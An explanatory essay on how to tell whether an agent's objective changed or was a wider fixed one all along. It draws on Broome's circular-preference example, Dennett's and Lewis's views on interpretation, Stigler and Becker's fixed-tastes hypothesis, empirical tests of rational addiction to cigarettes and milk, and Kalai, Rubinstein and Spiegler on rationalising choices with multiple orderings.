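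The charge of inconsistency is easier to answer than the charge of vacuity. A theorist can treat maximising utility as a description of how the agent trades off her ends, not as one of those ends. Piper allows that an outsider could use it as a standard for assessing actions. But then the theorist has to specify the ends, or at least which outcomes count as different, because otherwise any conduct will fit the description. A more specific wider objective, such as wanting a record of how states present themselves, avoids the dilemma because some purchases would count against it.

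### Maurice stays at home

It is hard to say which outcomes count as different. In an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods*, a man called Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the example and the debate that followed. With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, Maurice's preferences are

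H > R > M > H,

which breaks transitivity. Maurice protests that staying at home is not the same thing in both cases. If he turns down a mountaineering trip to stay at home, he looks like a coward, and if he turns down Rome, he doesn't. So we should split H into Hᵣ, staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Hₘ, staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His preferences are then

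Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ,

and the circle has gone. The collector's conditional objective depends on the same device, since it splits coins by date.

Broome answers Maurice's protest, which sounds reasonable, by pointing out that transitivity forbids nothing if people may split an outcome whenever their preferences go round in a circle. His rule is to count outcomes as distinct if and only if something about them would justify a preference between them. Maurice may therefore split H if the wish not to look like a coward is a good enough reason to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, but not merely because one of the choices came on a Tuesday. Broome also offers a variant, in which people may split outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between the parts unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Maurice could then distinguish staying at home on a Tuesday from staying at home on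 a Wednesday, but he couldn't use the distinction to show that his preferences aren't circular.

To apply either version, somebody has to decide which preferences are rational in themselves, but followers of David Hume think that no preference is irrational in itself. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this view, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. He argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one, because moderate Humeans have no grounds for objecting to a split, and splitting can remove any circle.

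The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humeans by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. If Maurice prefers Hᵣ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that last choice, since Hᵣ means staying at home after turning down Rome, but he can ask himself which he would prefer. If he never noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care how his options were related, his preferences are irrational after all.

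Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for a different reason. She loves Rome but gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she has no reason to prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. In her case it is better to split Rome into two outcomes, Rₕ when she could have stayed at home and Rₘ when the alternative was mountaineering, which gives the ordering Rₘ > M > H > Rₕ. Mamou concludes that decision theory can check preferences for consistency only after someone has listed everything the agent cares about, and that a separate theory must supply that list. Maurice may list three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete.

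Broome's rule is too strict for the collector's case. A date alone is no reason to prefer coins to stamps, so the rule would exclude her conditional objective unless something else about year four mattered, such as a full stamp album. But suppose she cares a great deal about the number three, for no reason she can give, and decided at the outset to turn from stamps to coins after three years. Her preference may be irrational, but the conditional objective describes it correctly. Broome asks what a rational agent may prefer, but we are asking what this agent did prefer, so it seems better to ask, as Dreier does, whether the difference matters to her. An observer may then distinguish coins by date only if she cared about the date, and he needs some evidence of this besides the coins she bought in year four.

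### Is there a fact about what she wanted?

Some philosophers hold that there is a plain fact about what the collector wanted, and that receipts are just poor evidence of it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this view to how we think about infections, where someone either has a certain virus or doesn't, and an outsider can guess well or badly. Jerry Fodor defended a strong version. According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he held that beliefs and similar states are real only if the pattern we dimly see in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in the brain.

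This kind of realism is most persuasive when we compare two people. Imagine two collectors with identical receipts. One decided in her first year that she would turn to coins in her fourth, and never forgot it. The other never thought about coins until her fourth year. If someone had asked them in year two what they would be collecting in five years' time, they would have given different answers. Some difference between them must account for that, and it existed in year two whether or not anyone asked. So a claim about what someone wanted can be meaningful and true even if all the evidence has been lost. Realism is less persuasive about a third collector who always had a vague feeling that she might move on to something else one day. It isn't obvious that her brain must either contain a plan to turn to coins or lack one.

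Dennett thinks we don't need to look for a separate inner fact. We attribute beliefs and desires using what he calls the *intentional strategy*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. If we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour in detail this way, then on his view it really does have beliefs and desires.

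Dennett can reject lookup objectives because they give us no predictive power that we didn't have before. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it does stay there. But we already knew it would, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The sceptic likewise wrote the lookup objective to match the collector's receipts. Checking for added predictive power works in the same way for people, companies and machines, and it doesn't require examining their internal workings.

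Objectives need not be only a convenient way of talking. In *True Believers*, Dennett insists that although we are free to use the intentional strategy or not, its success or failure is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many quite different movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In an earlier passage, which Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett had treated the choice of strategy as a pragmatic matter, whether or not the object really has beliefs.

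Sometimes, however, two descriptions succeed equally well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts most of what she does and dismisses the rest as noise, but they make different mistakes. Brown may predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count this as one more miss, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Neither may do better over the long run, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then make one of them right. If "her objective changed" and "she had a wider objective" were rivals of this kind, no further fact about the collector would settle which was right.

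Dennett expects such ties between interpretations to be rare for people. We can keep some interpretations only by adding wilder and wilder stories, such as that a woman with a loaded gun thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates. Fewer interpretations also fit an agent that can perceive and do more. A simple thermostat's states could just as well be about the water level in a tank if we connected it to one. This is much less plausible for a device that can also see people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping.

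David Lewis thought that how well an interpretation fits could not settle the matter, even if we took account of everything a person would do in any circumstances. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he gives a simplified picture in which an interpretation consists of two functions. C gives the person's probability for each way the world might be, and V gives the value she places on it. An interpretation fits if, whatever evidence she receives, she does what has the highest expected value. Now take two possible worlds in which the collector sees and does exactly the same things. In one of them everything that she never sees is pleasant, and in the other it is horrible. Suppose that a sensible interpretation gives the pleasant world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the horrible world a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10. Together they contribute

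0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

to the expected value of what she does. If we swap the two worlds' numbers, they still contribute 8, so the new interpretation fits her conduct exactly as well. But according to the new interpretation, she thinks that the unseen world is probably horrible, and that is how she likes it.

Lewis concluded that something besides fit must help determine what people want. He proposed that some contents are more *eligible* than others because they involve more natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Green, for example, is more natural than grue. Similarly, we should presume that a person has a basic desire for long life, rather than a basic desire for long life unless she was born on a Monday and for a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was.

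Lewis applied the idea to Saul Kripke's puzzle about an operation called *quaddition*. Quadding two numbers gives their sum unless either exceeds a certain bound, in which case it gives 5. The puzzle is what makes it true that a person doing sums intends to add and not to quadd. Lewis defends the naive answer. Quadding means doing something different once the numbers get big, and nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so he intends to add. We can say the same about the collector. If nothing in her before year four amounted to an intention to buy different things in different years, she wanted stamps and not stoins, and her objective later changed.

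Lewis's proposal matches how we interpret one another, since nobody wonders whether a neighbour has the Monday desire. But it doesn't always favour change. "Things that governments issue" is a more natural category than "stoins", and it covers both stamps and coins. Eligibility also creates only a presumption, which a letter from the collector's first year could overturn. And philosophers disagree about whether some properties are more natural than others in Lewis's sense. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, report that some have embraced the idea enthusiastically while others regard it as a grave turn for the worse in metaphysics.

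Lewis's simplified picture also leaves out the kind of change at issue here. New evidence alters the person's probabilities, but V stays the same throughout her life, so every change in her preferences derives from a change in her probabilities. Lewis listed changes of basic values among his omissions and conjectured that perverse interpretations would still fit if such changes were included. That seems likely, because an interpreter who may also let V change over time has more freedom.

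Fodor, Dennett and Lewis would probably disagree about the student who dropped law for music. Suppose that "the student wanted an audience all along" and "the student wanted law first, then music" predict the student's later choices equally well, and that an audience is as natural a thing to want as music. Fodor would still expect something in the student's brain to make one of the accounts true. Dennett would accept that there may be no fact of the matter. Lewis's presumption would not favour either account, so it would be indeterminate which was right unless something else about the student favoured one.

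## What came of assuming that tastes never change?

An economist who wants to forecast ticket sales, unlike a philosopher, has to choose whether to describe the student who dropped law for music as having changed objectives or as having pursued a wider one all along. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) chose the wider objective for everyone. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which most people take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be a matter of taste. Stigler and Becker preferred to think of tastes as like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

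Stigler and Becker complained that when economists put a change in behaviour down to a change in tastes, they stop explaining and leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. If tastes are fixed, the economist has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They called fixed tastes an assertion about the world, which logic alone couldn't establish, and asked readers to judge it by how much it helped to explain. So they tried to explain four kinds of behaviour that seem to show tastes changing (addiction, custom, advertising and fashion) with tastes held constant.

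### Music appreciation

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This sounds like a gradual change of objective. Stigler and Becker replied that people don't want concerts and records for their own sake. They combine them with time and skill to produce what they do want, which in this case is "music appreciation". Let M be the amount of appreciation a listener produces and Z everything else she values. Her utility is

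U = U(M, Z),

and this function stays the same all her life. She produces appreciation from the time *t* that she spends on music and her skill as a listener, S:

M = f(*t*, S).

More time or more skill gives more appreciation, and skill makes each hour more productive. She acquires the skill partly by listening. In year *j* it depends on how much music she appreciated in earlier years and on her education, E:

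S*ⱼ* = h(M*ⱼ*₋₁, M*ⱼ*₋₂, …, E*ⱼ*).

Nobody sells music appreciation, so it has no market price, but it still costs her something to produce. Economists call this cost a *shadow price*. In the model it is

shadow price = *w*/MP − A,

where *w* is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later by making her more skilled.

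Suppose an hour of her time is worth £12. As a novice she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs her £6, if we ignore A. Ten years later she gets 4 units from an hour, so each costs her £3. People usually buy more of a thing when its price halves, so she consumes more music appreciation than she used to, although U hasn't changed. A lowers the price further for the young, who have many years to use the skill, and it falls towards zero near the end of life.

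Whether she also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly she responds to the lower price. Say she wanted 10 units at £6, which took 5 hours. If she wants 30 units at £3, she now spends 7½ hours. If she wants only 15, she spends 3¾ hours, less than before, even though she appreciates more music. Listening time is therefore more likely to grow with experience when demand is *elastic*, meaning it responds strongly to price. Stigler and Becker also inferred that the growth should be stronger in youth than in old age. They added that if education helps people learn from listening, it would explain why educated people consume more of the music that educated people like.

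Music appreciation is a general objective that the novice's few concerts and the enthusiast's many both serve. But the model also has to include the listener's past, through S, just as the observer had to include the collector's three years of collecting stamps to explain why coins had come to appeal to her.

Stigler and Becker note that skill raises the marginal utility of time spent on music, which is the benefit of one more hour. The same story can therefore be told in Marshall's words, with a person's taste for music growing, if "taste" means how much she gets out of another hour rather than the function U, which hasn't changed.

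### Euphoria and distinction

In the heroin model, by contrast, users want "euphoria", which they produce from heroin, and each experience of it reduces the "euphoric capital" that makes later doses effective. The shadow price of euphoria therefore rises and users consume less of it, but they may still take more heroin. Suppose a dose at first yields 4 units of euphoria, and a user wants 12 units a week, which takes 3 doses. When a dose later yields only 2 units, he needs 5 doses if he cuts back to 10 units a week, but only 2 if he cuts back to 4.

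So heroin use grows if the demand for euphoria is *inelastic*, meaning that it responds weakly to price. Stigler and Becker concluded that this insensitivity to price leads to addiction, whereas people commonly say that addiction causes the insensitivity. They also concluded that taxes and prison sentences for dealers would mostly take resources from addicts without reducing their use much, and that a user who foresaw all the harm and took heroin anyway would be better off than if someone had stopped him.

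For fashion, the thing that people want all along is "social distinction". Someone who bought jackets with shoulder pads one year and without them the next wanted to be distinguished in both years. Stigler and Becker admit that this sounds circular, because people seem to choose new things simply for being new. They answer that runners on a track aren't trying to reach a new destination either. They write a person's distinction as

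R = D + *h*,

where D comes from her social surroundings and *h* from her own efforts. When her neighbours start to dress better, D falls, so she spends more on clothes to make up for it. This would explain why people feel forced to follow fashions, and why rich countries pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both. Fashion should also be strongest in things that other people see and that don't last long. There are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses.

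Custom and advertising get similar treatment. When the world changes, old people change their ways less than young people because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. Advertising makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of something they already wanted. This in effect lowers the shadow price of what they wanted, so advertising can raise sales without changing tastes.

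### Where the freedom went

Stigler and Becker objected to explaining behaviour by changing tastes because of the "endless degrees of freedom they provide". An economist who may change a person's tastes at will can account for anything the person does. Prices and incomes are harder to abuse, since we can often observe them, and economic theory restricts the responses to them that an economist can assume, in particular by requiring demand curves to slope downwards. Stigler and Becker thought that appeals to changing tastes had mostly disguised failures of analysis.

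Stigler and Becker called their own hypothesis "trivial", because it only meant applying standard economic logic as widely as possible, and also a demanding challenge, because it meant not giving up on hard problems. They listed questions they couldn't answer, such as why we have inflation and why few Jews farm, and expected readers to soon think of a dozen more, but they didn't count any of these against the hypothesis. That's reasonable if "tastes never change" is advice about where to look for explanations. But such advice can be useful even if tastes do change, and if failures don't count against the hypothesis, its survival isn't evidence that tastes are fixed.

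The editor and referee at the *American Economic Review*, which published the paper, also had doubts. Freedman (2016) prints the editor's letter of April 1976 in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*. The editor and referee liked the paper but not its "self-congratulatory tone". They thought the section on advertising was the most original, but the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield "any conceptually refutable hypotheses". The editor also gave the paper's subtitle as "There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions", which may have been a joke, since the printed version has no subtitle.

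Joke or not, it identifies a real difficulty. Suppose an observer can tell how much a listener values *t* hours of music in year *j*. Call this V*ⱼ*(*t*). If V*ⱼ* rises from year to year, he can say that her tastes changed. But he can also write

V*ⱼ*(*t*) = U(f(*t*, S*ⱼ*)),

keep U fixed and let S*ⱼ* rise. If S may be anything at all, he can always do this, because he can let S*ⱼ* be the year itself. That gives him a conditional objective with a clause for every year, and the freedom he took away from tastes is back under the name of skill. Stigler and Becker say themselves that they have "partly translated" unstable tastes into variables in the production functions.

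The music model can be tested only because Stigler and Becker also say where skill in listening comes from. A listener gains it from earlier listening and from education, and never loses it by listening. A man who suddenly became devoted to opera at fifty, having heard no music and learned nothing about it, would be evidence against the model. The heroin model is less testable, since nobody measures euphoria or euphoric capital separately from heroin use. In a footnote, Stigler and Becker propose a way to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones. If the present and future prices of everything used to produce a commodity rose by the same known percentage, economists could estimate the elasticity of demand for it from how much people cut back. Low elasticity would suggest a harmful addiction, and high elasticity a beneficial one. This partly answers the editor's complaint. But an economist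 who found a harmful addiction with highly elastic demand could still adjust the production function, and Stigler and Becker don't say when he would have to stop.

### Are fixed tastes less ad hoc?

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines how much a theory with fixed tastes can explain by comparing three models of how an agent's preferences might change. In the first, *classical conditioning*, they change only because the agent gets new information. She starts with a probability P for each proposition, and when she learns that A is true, her new probabilities Q are

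Q(·) = P(· | A),

the probabilities she already gave to everything else on the supposition that A was true. The lottery case works like this. In the second model, *Jeffrey conditioning*, her prior beliefs may also change, while her fundamental desires stay fixed. In the third, *generalised conditioning*, her fundamental desires may change too.

A man who gives up meat may have read that it is bad for his heart, which fits the first model. He may have become less confident that animals feel nothing, without learning any particular fact about them, which fits the second. Or he may have begun to care about animals' suffering while his beliefs about them stayed the same. Only the third model allows for this last case, which is the only one where a fundamental preference has changed.

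A defender of fixed tastes has to fit the third kind of case into one of the first two models by supposing that some belief changed without anyone noticing. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) quotes Bradley's objection that these assumptions "may well be as ad hoc" as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. To explain heroin use without a change of taste, for instance, we have to assume a hidden commodity, a hidden stock of capital and the right elasticity of demand.

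Stigler and Becker had said that no other approach was comparable to assuming fixed tastes in generality and power. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that this can't be right as it stands, because a model in which tastes may change usually includes the fixed-taste model as a special case, and so is at least as general. The better defence of fixed tastes is that they explain enough and are simpler, but whether they are simpler depends on the case. With fixed tastes, the commuter who hears about roadworks is simple to explain, but the man who began to care about animals is probably complicated to explain.

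Either side may be guilty of ad hoc explanation, so the charge generally doesn't settle much. Strohmaier and Messerli, who believe that fundamental preferences do change, concede that it is too easy to explain anything puzzling by postulating a change. They recommend that people who share their view still try explanations like Stigler and Becker's.

### Splitting outcomes to keep preferences fixed

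*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2013) describes a more general way to explain away changes of preference. The theorist divides the options into finer and finer outcomes, until the agent's preferences among those outcomes plausibly never change, and treats each original option as a gamble over them. If the agent's preference between two options changes, he says that she learned something about which fine outcomes they lead to. Strohmaier and Messerli read the account of fashion this way. The theorist splits "jacket with shoulder pads" into a jacket that brings distinction and a jacket that doesn't, and the buyer learns one spring that shoulder pads no longer bring distinction. Maurice also used splitting to defend his circular preferences, but here it is used to explain away a change over time.

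Dietrich and List think that the strategy can work in some cases but not all. If every change of preference comes from learning, it has to follow the rules of learning. A person who updates by Bayes's rule can't come to believe something to which she gave zero probability. On this view, the man who gave up meat must already have had in mind every outcome that later moved him, and thought each one possible. But people often change because they notice something that had never occurred to them.

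An agent with fixed preferences over whole courses of events also has no reason to restrict his own later choices. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar. He prefers not to drink, but he predicts that inside he would notice everything tempting about wine and prefer to drink. If his preferences were fixed and he expected to learn nothing in the bar, he could go in and order water.

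A third difficulty is that people change back. Someone may want wine every evening and regret it every morning. Learning only rules possibilities out, so whatever he learned on Monday evening he should still know on Tuesday morning. The theorist could say that each evening brings a new fact about that evening's wine, but would then need separate outcomes for every evening and every combination of evenings, which Dietrich and List call a combinatorial explosion. To keep a single preference ordering, the theorist would have to assume that an ordinary drinker has beliefs and preferences about this enormous number of outcomes.

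Their own proposal also keeps something fixed. At any moment, some properties of the options matter to the agent's motivation and others don't. Suppose that for cakes the only such properties are being sweet and being healthy, and that the agent ranks combinations of them as follows:

sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither.

This ranking never changes. But when she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet, and when she thinks only about health, she prefers the healthy one. Her preference changes although she has learned nothing new about either cake. Dietrich and List call the fixed ranking a *weighing relation* and distinguish it from a preference.

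A defender of wider objectives could reply that the weighing relation is itself a deeper preference, between cakes as the agent sees them. Dietrich and List accept this as an alternative reading of their model, in which her fundamental preferences are stable and her perception of cakes varies. They think the two readings give different psychological accounts of her, so psychology may have to decide between them. This seems right, because both readings have the same mathematics, which can't show whether a person who stops noticing sweetness still wants it.

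### What heroin does to the brain

Strohmaier and Messerli argue more directly against the account of heroin. They hold that preferences are mental states realised by the brain. Because heroin interferes with how the brain works, we know of a causal route by which it could alter a user's fundamental preferences, and sometimes the interference is so great that it would be surprising if none of them changed. They think that sleep deprivation, brain damage, growing up and pregnancy may change preferences in a similar way. Anyone who says that tastes stayed the same through all this needs to explain why the usual causal story is wrong, which Stigler and Becker do not do.

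The argument has force for anyone who thinks people really have the preferences we attribute to them, but not for an economist who uses "preference" only as a summary of choices. Even so, it shows only that heroin could have changed what the user wants. Stigler and Becker also think heroin changes him, because it uses up his euphoric capital, which must also be somewhere in his brain. The disagreement is about which change took place. Suppose a treatment made each dose as effective as the first. If the user wants euphoria no more than he ever did, he should go back to 3 doses a week. If he keeps taking 5, the lower yield of each dose can't be the whole explanation.

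### A prediction about next year's prices

The idea that addicts have stable preferences became much easier to test in 1988, when Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of *rational addiction*. In the version that Dragone and Raggi (2021) set out in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, a person's utility in each period depends on her consumption *c* of the addictive good, her consumption *q* of everything else and a stock A, which her past consumption has built up:

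A(*t*) = *c*(*t* − 1) + (1 − δ) × A(*t* − 1).

Here δ is the share of the old stock that wears off each period. She chooses *c* and *q* over time to maximise

Σ β*ᵗ* × U(*c*(*t*), *q*(*t*), A(*t*)),

where β is a number below 1 by which she discounts each further period. The larger the stock, the more she gains from another unit of the good. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also makes her worse off overall.

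Suppose a smoker learns in December that cigarettes will cost more from next December. She expects to smoke less then. One benefit of smoking this year is that it makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable, and that benefit is smaller if she will smoke fewer of them. So she has a reason to cut down before the price rises. Most earlier models treated addiction as a habit, in which past smoking strengthens the taste for smoking today. A smoker with such a habit who never looks ahead would not respond to next year's price.

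Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this response in American data. They used annual cigarette sales per head in each state from 1955 to 1985 to test whether one year's sales depended on sales in the year before and the year after. They couldn't simply compare neighbouring years, because whatever makes people in a state smoke heavily one year probably makes them smoke heavily the next. So they used next year's prices to isolate the part of next year's smoking that prices explain. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) observe in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that this in effect tests whether people smoke less this year when the price goes up next year.

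Smokers seemed to take future prices into account. In the 1990 working paper, a 10 percent price rise that lasted only one year reduced smoking by about 3 percent in that year, 1.5 percent in the year after and 0.7 percent in the year before. A permanent 10 percent rise reduced smoking by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. The 0.7 percent drop is the important figure for the theory, because people who smoked purely out of past habit would have no reason to cut down before a price rise. Other researchers ran similar tests on cigarettes and other substances, mostly with similar results.

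Gruber and Köszegi doubted that these tests showed foresight. Smokers can't respond to next year's price unless they know it, and states enacted only 8 of their 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. The data recorded sales from wholesalers, which may rise before a tax increase because people stock up. Prices might also rise fastest in the states where smoking is falling fastest, so low sales this year would go with high prices next year even if no smoker had thought ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi reran the test with taxes in place of prices, the coefficient on next year's tax had the wrong sign over the original period. When they allowed each state its own trend, higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year.

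So Gruber and Köszegi designed a different test. They searched state legislative histories for the dates on which each tax increase became law and took effect. For 68 of the increases, the two dates were at least a full month apart, and the longest gap was seven months. During the gap, smokers could know that the price was about to rise. To measure smoking month by month without the problem of stockpiling, they used birth records, which from 1989 recorded how much the mother smoked. There were about 4 million births a year, and a typical state had some 5,300 a month. About 16 percent of the mothers smoked, averaging 12 cigarettes a day.

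They found that smoking fell after a state announced a tax increase but before the increase took effect. New mothers aren't typical smokers. Some of them may also have under-reported their smoking, but this would bias the result only if under-reporting rose and fell with the taxes. The finding is good evidence that smokers look ahead, and it counts against theories in which they respond only to the past.

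### Is milk addictive?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test to foods that nobody considers addictive. Using annual national figures for Canada, they found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

They traced the problem by simulating consumption that depended only on the current price and on random influences that faded slowly, so that a high year tended to follow a high year. No simulated consumer looked ahead or formed a habit, yet the standard test often found rational addiction. This false result was likely when consumption was strongly correlated from one year to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices also made it likely.

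We can see how persistence alone might mislead by ignoring prices and supposing that each year's consumption, measured from its average, is ρ times last year's plus a random shock. The best estimate of this year's consumption from the years on either side is then

ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (last year's + next year's).

If ρ is 0.9, the multiplier is about 0.5. Next year's consumption helps predict this year's only because it partly depends on this year's. But it seems to matter just as much as last year's, so the results look like evidence of foresight as well as habit. Using prices to isolate part of next year's consumption is supposed to keep this pattern from being mistaken for foresight, but the simulations showed that it often fails.

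Dragone and Raggi reanalyzed the same Canadian data with a different equation. The standard test relies on a condition that a rational addict's consumption must satisfy from one year to the next, but infinitely many paths satisfy it, and on all but one of them consumption eventually explodes. They worked out the equation for the remaining path, which contains last year's consumption and the prices in different years, but not next year's consumption, which had caused much of the trouble. Their estimates are in the table, with standard errors in brackets in the last column.

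| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

All four goods show persistence, but the effect of next year's price is clearly different from zero only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi conclude that smoking fits the theory and the other three don't. The contrast with milk is less secure than it looks, because the estimate for milk (0.285) is twice the size of the one for cigarettes but much less precise. Dragone and Raggi count a clear response to next year's price in either direction as a sign of foresight, so milk would have passed this test too if more data had confirmed its estimate.

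If a test is about as likely to find rational addiction in milk as in cigarettes, a positive result for cigarettes gives us hardly any reason to believe the theory. But the milk result doesn't show that smokers ignore the future, and the evidence from announced taxes doesn't depend on the standard test. The milk result also doesn't show that the theory is vacuous. Auld and Grootendorst could recognise a false positive only because we know from other evidence that people don't crave milk. A theorist determined to save the test could have claimed that milk is addictive after all, which would have been a step towards a theory that nothing could refute.

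### Looking ahead to a different taste

Even a perfect test of foresight would leave open whether tastes change. Dragone and Raggi describe the stock A as the means by which past choices affect current preferences, while Becker and Murphy treat the same stock as part of a utility function that never changes. The equation is the same in both descriptions. A smoker who thinks "every packet will make me want cigarettes more" has as much reason to cut down before a tax rise as one who thinks "every packet will use up my capital". The evidence from announced taxes counts only against the view that smokers don't think about next year at all.

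Gruber and Köszegi made the difficulty worse by building a second model that fits their data equally well. Becker and Murphy's smoker is *time-consistent*, which means that she carries out her plans unless she learns something new. In the second model she gives extra weight to whatever happens today. Suppose that she counts everything later than today at half its value, and that a cigarette brings 6 units of pleasure when she smokes it and 10 units of harm later on. On Monday, Tuesday's cigarette is worth

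½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2,

so she resolves not to smoke it. On Tuesday it is worth

6 − ½ × 10 = 1,

and she smokes it. She has learned nothing overnight. She also looks ahead, and would cut down before a tax rise much as a time-consistent smoker would, so figures for smoking and taxes couldn't tell the two apart.

The choice between the models affects how heavily a government should tax cigarettes. If smokers are time-consistent, it should tax them only for the harm they do to other people. If they aren't, it should also consider the harm they do to themselves against their own earlier wishes. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a pack, about a hundred times the harm to others, and estimated that even modest inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher. They preferred the second model because of evidence other than sales figures. Psychologists had found in experiments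 that people go back on their earlier plans, and many smokers say they want to quit, fail to, and look for devices to stop them from smoking, which a time-consistent smoker wouldn't need.

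## Is the claim that an objective changed any easier to refute?

Stigler and Becker complained that economists can explain anything if they are free to assume that people's tastes changed. They were right, and the same complaint applies to anyone who says that an objective changed. After the fact, one observer can say that the collector had a single objective covering both stamps and coins, and another can say that her objective changed whenever her purchases did.

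The two observers can translate each other's accounts. Suppose one of them credits her with a separate objective each year, and let Uₜ(*x*) be the value that she places on buying *x* in year *t*. The other credits her with a single objective W, which may depend on the date. Then

W(*x*, *t*) = Uₜ(*x*)

turns any series of yearly objectives into a single wider one, and any wider one into a series. Whatever purchases one observer can fit, the other can fit too, as long as what she buys in one year doesn't affect what she can buy in the next. Without limits, both can fit all 64 of the records in which she buys either stamps or coins in each of six years, so both claims are vacuous. If one observer allows himself at most one change and the other allows himself at most one date in W, both can fit the same 12 records, and either could turn out to be wrong.

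### How many objectives are enough?

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how many objectives an observer needs to explain a person's choices if he may use a different one for each choice. They assume he knows only what she picks from every possible menu drawn from N options. The complete list of her picks is a *choice function*. An *ordering* ranks the options from best to worst without ties. A set of orderings rationalises her choices if each pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one of the orderings.

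With N orderings, the observer can explain any choice by putting a different option at the top of each and citing the one that puts her pick first. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough. The observer takes some option *b* that she does not pick from the full menu. For every other option *x*, he writes an ordering with *x* first and *b* second. If she picks *x*, the ordering for *x* explains it. If she picks *b*, the menu must lack some option *x*, because she doesn't pick *b* from the full menu. The ordering for that *x* then ranks *b* highest among the available options.

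Suppose there are three options, and she picks *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} but *b* from {*a*, *b*}. No single ordering fits, because her first choice requires *a* to rank above *b* and her second requires the reverse. Two orderings are enough:

*a* > *b* > *c* and *c* > *b* > *a*.

The ordering that starts with *a* explains why she chose *a* from the full menu. The ordering that starts with *c* ranks *b* second, which explains why she chose *b* when *c* was missing. The observer hasn't seen her choose from {*a*, *c*} or {*b*, *c*}, but neither choice could refute his account, since each possible pick is the best option under one of his orderings. Only picking *b* from the full menu would have contradicted both orderings.

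Three options allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 choice functions, counting the menus with at least two items. A single ordering explains 6 of them, and the other 18 need two. As the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero. If someone picked at random from every menu that could be made from 50 dishes, explaining her choices would almost certainly take 49 orderings. We therefore learn nothing about her from an explanation that uses 49 orderings, but we would learn something from one that uses two, because two orderings can explain hardly any of the possible choice functions. Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the smallest number of orderings that works, and taking an explanation less seriously the more orderings it needs.

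The orderings are assigned to menus, not dates. If a person faces each menu on a different evening, an observer can describe the orderings as objectives that the person had at different times. The observer may then need far more changes than objectives, since the person might alternate between two objectives every night.

The number of orderings is a crude measure of whether an objective changed. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. As in the case of *a*, *b* and *c*, these choices need two orderings. But Amartya Sen suggested that the customer may learn something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. If so, his objective was a good dinner in both cases.

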